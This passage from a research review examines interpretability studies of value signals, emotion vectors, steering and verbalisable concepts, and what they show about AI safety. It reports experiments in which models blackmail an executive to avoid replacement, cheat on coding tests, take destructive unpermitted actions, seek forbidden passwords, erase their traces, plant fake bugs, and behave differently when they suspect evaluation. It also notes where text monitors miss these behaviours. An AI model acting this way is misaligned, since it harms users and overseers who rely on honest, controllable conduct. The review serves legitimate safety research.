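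That difference matters when testing whether reasoning drives an agent's choices. An agent that ignores a warning researchers have pasted into its reasoning may still respond to the same warning when it writes one itself. In a long task, a fair test would generate many continuations from the moment the agent reads the decisive fact, then compare those in which it raises the problem unprompted with those in which it doesn't. A probe at that moment would show how much of the difference between the two groups was predictable before the agent wrote anything about the problem.

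## Changing value and emotion signals inside a model

To test whether a model uses a value signal when it makes safe choices, researchers have to find a candidate signal inside it, change that signal, and see whether the choices change. Studies from 2026 offer two candidates: a small set of neurons that track how likely the model is to succeed, and directions in its activations that correspond to emotions.

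### Neurons that track the chance of success

Reinforcement learning has an exact measure of how good a situation is, called state value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, apply it to a model partway through a problem:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_T)\mid s_t\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the question plus everything the model has written by step $t$, $s_T$ is the finished response, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value is therefore the chance that the model will answer correctly if it continues from step $t$.

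The temporal-difference error measures how much a step changes that chance:

$$\delta_t=\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$, a step that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9 has an error of +0.5, and a mistake that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2 has an error of −0.7. After the last step, the actual reward replaces the next estimate, so the error is $r(s_T)-V(s_T)$. Dopamine neurons respond in roughly this way to outcomes that are better or worse than expected.

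Xu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate value from the activations of one layer of the model, adjusting it until its temporal-difference errors were small. They then discarded the inputs to which the network gave the least weight, leaving the "value neurons". With less than 1% of the inputs left, the network could still predict about as well as before whether the model would answer correctly, even before the model had written anything.

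To find "dopamine neurons", they split solutions into paragraphs and had the model finish each solution several times from every break to estimate the value there. They then trained a second network to predict large changes in estimated value from one break to the next, and pruned it in the same way.

The value neurons' early predictions were only modestly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. In the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The neurons' signal may partly reflect that long questions are hard.

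Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without value neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

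Zeroing the value neurons in layer 5 cut MATH500 accuracy to 1.2%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons in that layer left it at 77.0%.

The pattern suggests that reasoning depends on a value signal and recall doesn't, but mild general damage could produce much the same pattern. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 97% of the time, it solves 74% of such problems. If damage lowers the rate to 91% per step, it solves only 39%, while its accuracy on one-step recall questions falls by only about 6%. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because the selected neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activations, which a model might need for almost any task, and because a probe trained on different responses might select different neurons.

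Even if the value neurons do represent value, that value is expected correctness, not safety. On an impossible coding task, a value signal learned from a grader that only runs the tests would rise as the agent found a way to pass them by cheating. None of the benchmarks in the table measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

It is also unclear whether the model itself uses the signal. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, an outside program, rather than the model, used the dopamine network to pick the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random picks, so the signal was good enough to improve choices.

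### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The emotion research comes closer to Damasio's idea, because it looks for states that mark a situation as frightening, pleasant or hopeless. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

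$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}$$

Here $\bar h_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, and $v_e$ is its emotion vector. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, so that the vectors would reflect less of the stories' incidental content.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, including a fictional character's or the user's, rather than a lasting mood.

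To test whether the vectors are related to the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model compare 64 activities in pairs and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting spreadsheets scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

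They then added a vector while the model read half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that correlated more strongly with preference also tended to change it more when added (a correlation of 0.85).

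This is good evidence that the vectors can bias a stated preference, but weaker evidence about value, because adding "hostile" to the words "format data into tables" may change the model's representation of what the activity involves. Similarly, a person who turns down a job after hearing that the office is hostile is responding to a fact about the job. Stated preferences can also differ from behavior, as Marks and Vollberg found with gambles.

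### Blackmail and cheating

The steering experiments on conduct used the simulated company in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 normally resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model reasoned about how little time it had and decided on blackmail, then fell when it returned to ordinary emails. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

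Other emotions had less straightforward effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Fear of doing wrong may therefore restrain the model much as a somatic marker is supposed to restrain a gambler, though Anthropic suggests only that the model had lost its hesitation.

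The same account covers impossible coding tasks, including one where the model had to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. In that task, activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test data, and fell once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, reportedly from about 5% to 70%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

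The influence of these signals didn't always show in the model's text. With less "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capitals as it cheated and celebrated when the tests passed. Cheating rose just as much with more "desperate", but in some cases the written reasoning was composed and methodical. A monitor checking the text for distress would have missed those cases.

Steering the signal may still have worked through the reasoning, by making the model more likely to write a calm argument for the shortcut. Researchers could check this by keeping the steered reasoning, switching the steering off and resampling what follows, as *Thought Branches* proposes for hints.

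### When negative emotions make a model safer

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, reports that calm made a different kind of misconduct more likely. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each session just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times.

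Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. Personality directions such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" also reduced them. In unsteered sessions, the steps before a destructive action also showed more positive and less negative emotion than the steps before a harmless pause to think.

The likely reason is that the vectors changed how often the model deliberated before acting. Positive emotions made it act at once, while negative emotions and the careful personality traits made it think first, and thinking generally made destructive actions less likely. If so, the value signal affects whether the model reasons at all, and the model notices the risk by reasoning. To confirm this, researchers would need to steer the model while holding fixed whether it deliberates. Any remaining effect on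 destructive actions would have to come from something other than a change in how often it deliberates.

Sun, Li and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-8B in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder to steer the model along three scales: how pleasant an emotion is, how intense it is, and how much control it involves. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a mildly unpleasant state lowered the risk of unsafe output by 52.7% compared with a neutral one. A strong sense of control also lowered the risk, but partly by making the model reply that it couldn't answer. They compared their chosen features with random ones only on a logic test, so the safety result lacks its most important check.

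One signal in Mythos Preview looks more like a marker of bad actions than any of the emotions do. In a session where the model was searching a computer's memory for passwords it wasn't permitted to use, Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code. The model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused, though it might have been expected to search harder. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the search also stopped, but this was because the idea never came up and the model pursued the task by ordinary means.

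Anthropic's explanation is that the feature both represents the forbidden action and carries a negative connotation, so weak amplification brings the action to mind and strong amplification triggers a refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification did increase misconduct before stronger amplification led to refusals. The ten emotion vectors closest to the feature, including "disgusted" and "enraged", were all negative and intense, but the similarity was slight (a cosine of about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction). The feature could also work by convincing the model that the code is dangerous, which the model then acts on as it would any other fact.

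### Small tests on open models

An independent researcher repeated the blackmail test in 2026 on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. On one fixed prompt, the model chose blackmail about two thirds of the time, so the researcher could compare opposite choices made from the same prompt. When the model first identified its leverage, a probe could not reliably predict its choice. By the end of the model's reasoning, the probe's AUROC was about 0.74. This result fits a decision that forms during reasoning, though with only about 180 examples, the probe could have missed a weak early signal.

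The direction that best separated the two choices was almost useless for changing them. Subtracting it lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing it from every layer reduced the rate to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish.

The researcher then built a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation with different emotions, and added it at layer 16:

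| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

At double strength, the random directions used as a control destroyed the model's output, while the calm direction left most runs readable and free of blackmail. The calm direction therefore did something more specific than disturb the model. But there was no random control at the ordinary strength, where the results were cleanest.

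Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. With 15 runs, calm steering would have cut blackmail from 10 runs to 2, a drop that chance would rarely produce. Steering toward "desperate" would have raised it from 10 runs to 12, which could easily be luck. The experiment therefore supports the claim that calm reduces blackmail but provides little evidence about whether desperation increases it.

A test of cheating with the much smaller Gemma 2 2B complicates the claim about calm. The model had failed a coding task seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could set a variable that falsely marked the solution as verified, and did so in 26% of runs. Steering towards "calm" and "confident" together raised that to 44%, and steering away from them lowered it to 4%. When the model could instead cheat by using a file of stored answers, steering in either direction reduced cheating, from 46%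 to 8% or less at the strongest settings.

The same test also used probes that predicted cheating from the model's responses. Subtracting their directions did not consistently reduce cheating. Subtracting a direction built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions worked better, and in one version it lowered cheating from 65% to 20%. Two AI judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a direction representing permission, which is a fact about the situation, changed behaviour at least as well as emotion directions did.

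### Why a readable signal may not steer

A probe looks for any direction along which two kinds of case differ. Steering works only if later layers respond to that direction. Suppose $m$ is the model's preference for a harmful action, measured as a score. Adding a small amount $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ to the activations $h$ changes the preference by roughly

$$m(h+\alpha v)-m(h)\approx\alpha\,v\cdot\nabla m(h)$$

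The gradient $\nabla m(h)$ points in the direction that increases the preference $m(h)$ fastest. If $v$ is at right angles to this gradient, steering along $v$ does not change the preference, even if a probe can read $v$ accurately.

This may explain why only one of the decision and desperate directions changed Gemma 3 12B's choice, even though their cosine similarity was about 0.75. At that similarity, the part of one direction that is perpendicular to the other still has about 66% of its length, and the model could be using that part. An equally likely explanation is that the researcher applied the two directions at different layers and strengths.

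*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters in scenarios where a tool call was possible but against policy. The models either judged the call, answering ALLOW or BLOCK, or chose what to do next. In some cases, a model correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred to make it.

The models still had the information when they chose an action. A probe trained on their activations during judgement also worked on their activations during choice, with a best AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. Chen and colleagues then built one direction that pushed the judgement towards BLOCK and another that pushed the choice away from the forbidden call. At matched strength, the judgement direction affected the choice only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as the choice direction did.

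That comparison is a little unfair, since they built the second direction specifically to change the choice. In a more convincing experiment, they had each model give its judgement and then its choice in a single piece of text, and altered the activations just before the word BLOCK while keeping that word fixed. This changed the judgement signal a great deal, but it shifted the later choice no more reliably than a random change did.

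The model's written verdict could affect its choice much more. In Mistral Small, Chen and colleagues replaced the activations at the point of judgement with those from a matching scenario with a different policy, and allowed the verdict to change in response. The choice hardly changed when the verdict stayed the same, but changed strongly when the verdict flipped. In that model, the written verdict affected the action in a way that the hidden state behind it did not. All these results are based on scores for a fixed list of possible tool calls, so they show what the models preferred, not what they would have done over a long task.

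A truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 9B shows a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) broke the probe down into features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used reversed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. A probe can therefore include some of the features a model uses, but its weights alone don't show which ones.

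*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested whether a model's internal signal for a settled gain or loss affects how it gambles. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. Gemma 3 4B represented whether a gain or loss was settled, but steering that signal in either direction left the median bet unchanged. This null result is limited evidence because the steering also barely changed the model's answers when it was asked whether an outcome was settled, so it may have been a poor way to change even that belief.

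Steering can also work without a readable signal. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which examines medical errors, cites such a case. So a failed probe doesn't rule out a value signal.

### Concepts learned from human writing

The most serious objection to treating emotion vectors as value signals is that, according to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 inherited them from pretraining, when it learned to predict human writing. To continue a story well, a model needs to represent that a character is desperate and that desperate people do reckless things. Steering towards "desperate" may then make the model write what a desperate character would do. This would not require a signal built up from the model's own wins and losses, which is the kind of signal Damasio's patients lacked.

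Later training affects when the vectors become active. In Sonnet 4.5, it made the "broody" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" vectors less active. But in Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that emotion vectors were mostly about as active after this training as before it, while the directions for careful personality traits became more active. If training on outcomes left a protective disposition in that model, it is more visible in those traits than in the emotions.

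We also can't determine what a signal does now from its origin. People learn from stories and warnings that some actions are shameful, and that shame can restrain them even if they have never experienced the consequences. Similarly, an inherited concept could work as a value signal in a model if training had tied it to the right actions. The steering results show that emotion vectors can influence behavior, but not that they normally distinguish good options from bad ones. The reversal between blackmail and destructive actions suggests that a negative emotion vector isn't simply a signal to avoid an action.

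Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "emotion", not to the steering results. They argue that emotions interpret a situation and then reorganise how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that Claude represents the emotional meaning of a situation, but describe its vectors as learned concepts that affect the output like any other part of the context. They add that the brain patterns of human emotions vary, so a single consistent vector for fear looks more like the concept of fear than the emotion itself.

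Anthropic had already answered part of this critique by saying that its "functional emotions" need not involve feelings or work as human emotions do. In its view, calling a model desperate refers to a measurable pattern with measurable effects. That is a fair defence of the experiments, though it makes the claim weaker than the word "desperate" suggests. The Mythos Preview results better answer the second half of the critique, because emotion vectors there changed whether the model stopped to think, which is at least a change in how it dealt with the situation. Goldenberg and Gross discuss only the Sonnet 4.5 study, and they would probably ask for changes that last longer and affect more of the model's processing.

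*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a more specific alternative, in which the model may represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories will partly match these features. On this account, activation of the "desperate" vector falls when the model finds a cheat because the model has an option again.

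Peiris's best evidence is that desperation comes before cheating, while negative emotions in general prevent destructive actions. Differences between the situations would easily explain this conflict, but so would differences between the emotions, since frustration and desperation needn't have the same effects. Peiris also finds it odd that the "satisfied" signal rose in Mythos Preview while the model presented a wrong proof. This is weak evidence, because people are often satisfied with wrong proofs.

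The proposed test is better than the argument. In two episodes, early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. One wrote code that erased its own traces, and the other gave a less precise version of an answer it had seen by accident so that it wouldn't look suspicious. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and manipulation were active, but gave no readings for the emotion vectors. If those vectors didn't change, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most worrying conduct.

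If Peiris is right, steering towards "desperate" amounts to telling the model that it has run out of options, and the model could then arrive at blackmail by ordinary reasoning from that false premise. Researchers could test this by steering the model and asking it, before it acts, how much time it has, whom else it could contact and what would happen if it did nothing. If it gave the same answers as the unsteered model but chose blackmail three times as often, steering would have changed how it values the options. Steering would have changed its picture of the situation if, for example, it no longer mentioned writing to another executive.

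## Removing the concepts a model can put into words

Researchers usually test explicit reasoning by fixing, cutting or editing the text that a model writes before it acts. But a model can also reason without writing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This unwritten step counts as explicit reasoning if the model could state it and uses it to reach the answer.

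Editing a model's written text leaves its silent reasoning untouched, and that reasoning matters more as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model AISI had tested before could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

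In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for this silent content in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They focused on verbalisable representations, internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word now or later, even if it never says it. They then swapped or removed these states to see what changed.

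### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens measures what an internal state tends to make a model say. It starts from the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to these numbers passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and at every later one. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the size of each alteration. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and over 1,000 varied texts:

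$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts},\,t,\,u\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $z_u$ stands for the final activations at token $u$, which is either $t$ itself or a later token. The model already has a matrix, $W_U$, that converts its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying it after $J_\ell$ gives the lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

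The norm rescales the activations, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The top entries are the words that the state most inclines the model to say, on average across contexts.

Averaging over many texts separates what a state means from how a model uses it in one text. Suppose a state raises the score of "umbrella" by 2 in one text about packing and has no effect on that score in 999 others, but raises the score of "rain" by 0.5 in all 1,000. The average effect is 0.002 for "umbrella" and 0.5 for "rain", so the lens labels the state "rain".

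Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as only what a small number of directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Its contents make little sense in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they match the next word. In the layers between, they include concepts that the model is working with but not writing.

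### Silent steps that change the answer

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5, it answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers did, so the "spider" swap probably worked because the model was using "spider" to find the answer, not because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "eight".

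They also built a representation of each hidden step without using the lens, by averaging the model's activations over questions that implied the same concept. They then split this representation into a verbalisable part and a remainder. The verbalisable part carried 10 to 15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed 61% of the answers, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also kept the exchanged concept from re-entering the verbalisable part, exchanging the remainder changed only 6% of the answers.

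One of their examples resembles the gambling tasks. The prompt gave a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Words such as "repeat" were active when the outcome had made it happy, and words such as "switch" when it had made it sad. Exchanging them reversed the model's choice. The reaction to the outcome thus influenced the choice through a strategy that the model could state. However, the prompt had told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, which invites explicit reasoning.

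A verbalisable concept can also be active without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French". In a second experiment, they changed the model's count of the characters in a line from the forties to the sixties:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
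| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |
| State the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | F | S |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | Correct line breaks | Same line breaks |

The word "Spanish" was about as active when the model continued the passage as when it named the language, but only naming the language depended on it. The same problem arises with Maia and McClelland's players, but in a model, researchers can change the knowledge and see which choices result.

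### What fails and what survives

To suppress this content more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active verbalisable directions at every token. They exempted the ten most likely next words so that the model could still say what it was about to say. Three versions covered different ranges of layers.

The intact model almost always answered the questions with a hidden step correctly, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero under the heaviest removal. In a set of 14 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 also fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, trivia and writing sonnets. It did about as well as before at multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, and judging sentiment and grammar.

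Performance on school maths problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps can store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, the same model may depend on written reasoning in one setting and silent reasoning in another. Researchers who block only one of them could wrongly conclude that reasoning is unnecessary.

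Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the lost abilities as higher-order thinking and lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve this space. The trivia result doesn't fit that description well. The tasks the model can still do mostly involve picking, copying or classifying something, while the tasks it fails require it to produce its own answer. Part of the loss may therefore come from removing directions that help the model find words. The hidden-step questions are better evidence about reasoning, because the researchers also swapped single concepts in those questions and the model gave the answers that the new concepts implied.

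None of the 14 tasks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. If refusing familiar harmful requests is as automatic as continuing a Spanish passage, the model should still refuse them after the concepts are removed, but it should fail to refuse requests whose hidden danger it has to work out. That result would be half of the double dissociation needed to separate a value signal from explicit reasoning.

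### Taking away the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues tested safe choices by removing a single belief. They put Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated company where a model can blackmail an executive. The concepts "leverage" and "blackmail" became active as it read the emails about the affair, and the news of its shutdown activated "threat" and "survival". "Fake" and "fictional" were active early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

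They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this kind, including "simulation", "benchmark" and "mock", then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

| Result | Nothing removed | Test-related concepts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Some of the model's good conduct therefore depended on a fact it could state. That fits explicit reasoning, but not necessarily the kind developers want. The model may have seen no point in blackmailing an invented executive, or it may have expected someone to be watching. Removing the concepts doesn't show which reason applied. The removed fragments also included "fals" and "sham", so the model may have become more credulous generally and taken the threat of shutdown too seriously.

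The model still didn't attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs. Its written reasoning typically included ethical arguments, for example that blackmail is wrong whatever the model's situation. Suspicion of a test was evidently only one of the things holding it back. The rest of its restraint could have come from those ethical principles, or from a learned aversion that the written reasoning accompanied but didn't cause.

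### How often models suspect a test

The same suspicion is now very common. 凤凰网 reports that, in one of AISI's tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that monitoring relies on were weakening faster than they had expected.

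A model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

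A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line may also have hinted at what the testers wanted.

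Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that Google DeepMind researchers found Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's solution.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be an excuse for causing harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI security exercise. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Removing the test-related concepts would test whether the belief in a simulation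 had been permitting the attacks. If the attacks continued, that belief was probably a rationalisation.

Test awareness complicates most safety experiments on recent models. A safe choice may depend on the model's belief that it is being tested, which it wouldn't have in ordinary use. An intervention meant to change something else, such as steering with an emotion vector, may also strengthen or weaken that belief.

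### Principles a model would state if interrupted

If silent reasoning uses concepts that a model could put into words, then changing what the model would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took 10,000 tasks from the environments used in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, had the model begin each one, and stopped it at a random turn. Sometimes it had already done something wrong, such as rewriting a function to silence a failing test. They then inserted a question such as "Are there principles you should be thinking about that you haven't yet?" To produce a good answer, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and asked it to reflect on the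 case. They deleted the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the reflection. The model therefore practised saying what mattered in a situation without practising how to continue the task.

Neither test asked the model for a reflection. In the first, the model continued 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. A user then asked for a short progress report. The second test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (openly deceptive).

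After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active while the model was still reading the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed 176 such words and fragments for the first test and 63 for the second:

| Model | Fabricated bug | Deceptive role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, concepts removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained, concepts removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

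In the first test, removing the concepts undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement. In the second test, the role-plays, it undid 0.18 of the 0.33 improvement but also made the original model 0.10 worse. With the concepts removed from both models, the trained one was still better by 0.25, so most of the benefit in this test seems to have come from something other than those concepts.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence that principles a model can state can cause safe choices. Experiments that fix the written reasoning can't isolate the effect of its argument, and steering may change several things at once. Here, the researchers chose the principles, trained the model only to state them, found related concepts active before it answered, and reversed much of the effect by removing those concepts. The result shows that such principles can make a model more honest, but not that they are the usual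 cause of its honesty.

The first test also resembles the training. In both, a user interrupts a long task with a question, and the model writes a few candid sentences about what it has done. The model may have learned to answer candidly when interrupted in this way. The role-plays are less similar to the training, and the removed concepts explain less of the improvement there.

Alternatively, removing the directions may have affected how the model phrased a confession, not whether it decided to confess. A model that no longer tends to say "honestly" or "truth" may be less able to write an admission. Researchers could test this by removing the concepts only while the model reads the prompt, not while it writes. They could also remove unrelated but equally active concepts from the trained model to measure how much of the loss comes from general damage.

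### Feelings in the same space

The representations a model can put into words include reactions as well as facts. Opus 4.6 once failed to find a bug it was looking for and decided to plant one. The representation for "panic" became active at the comma where it changed course, and the one for "fake" became active as it wrote the word "add".

In another example, a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller, and the concept "dangerous" became active while the model read the message. This happened only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. "Dangerous" describes the dose but also marks the situation as bad, so it could belong to explicit reasoning or to a value signal, which a model could also put into words.

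Removing the concepts a model can put into words may therefore remove both feeling and knowledge. The words removed from the reflection-trained model included "constitution", which names a source of rules, and "ethical", which also expresses approval. A more careful experiment would first remove words that describe what happened, such as "edited" or "invented", then words that judge it, such as "wrong" or "shameful", and compare the results.

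A reaction such as an objection can also be active without controlling what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, then started its reply with the option it liked less. The word "BUT" became strongly active, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they started replies with a factual error or a choice that clearly didn't suit the person described, the model argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

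### Limits of a list of words

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in a text, appears as two separate words. No single word expresses a principle such as "don't report a result you didn't get", so the researchers removed a set of words associated with honesty. The lens also doesn't show how its words fit together, so a list containing "user", "model" and "deceive" wouldn't show who was deceiving whom.

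The lens is approximate in other ways. Even in the larger models, swapping one concept for another failed on 30% of the two-step questions, mostly when the original concept was only weakly active. Some of the word lists make no sense to a reader, and the researchers don't know whether the early layers hold no concepts that the model can put into words or hold them in a form the lens can't detect.

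A word can be active without being part of the model's reasoning about the task. One model had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests, which had made it misbehave more widely. When a user asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active as it began to answer. These words are useful to an auditor, but they may reflect a standing disposition rather than a plan. Conversely, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without these representations, just as it produces line breaks without them. The same could be true of a well-practised refusal.

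### Comparison with the human workspace

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared system that makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, wrote a commentary on the results, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with Anthropic's team. They call the discovery a landmark, though the results support their own theory.

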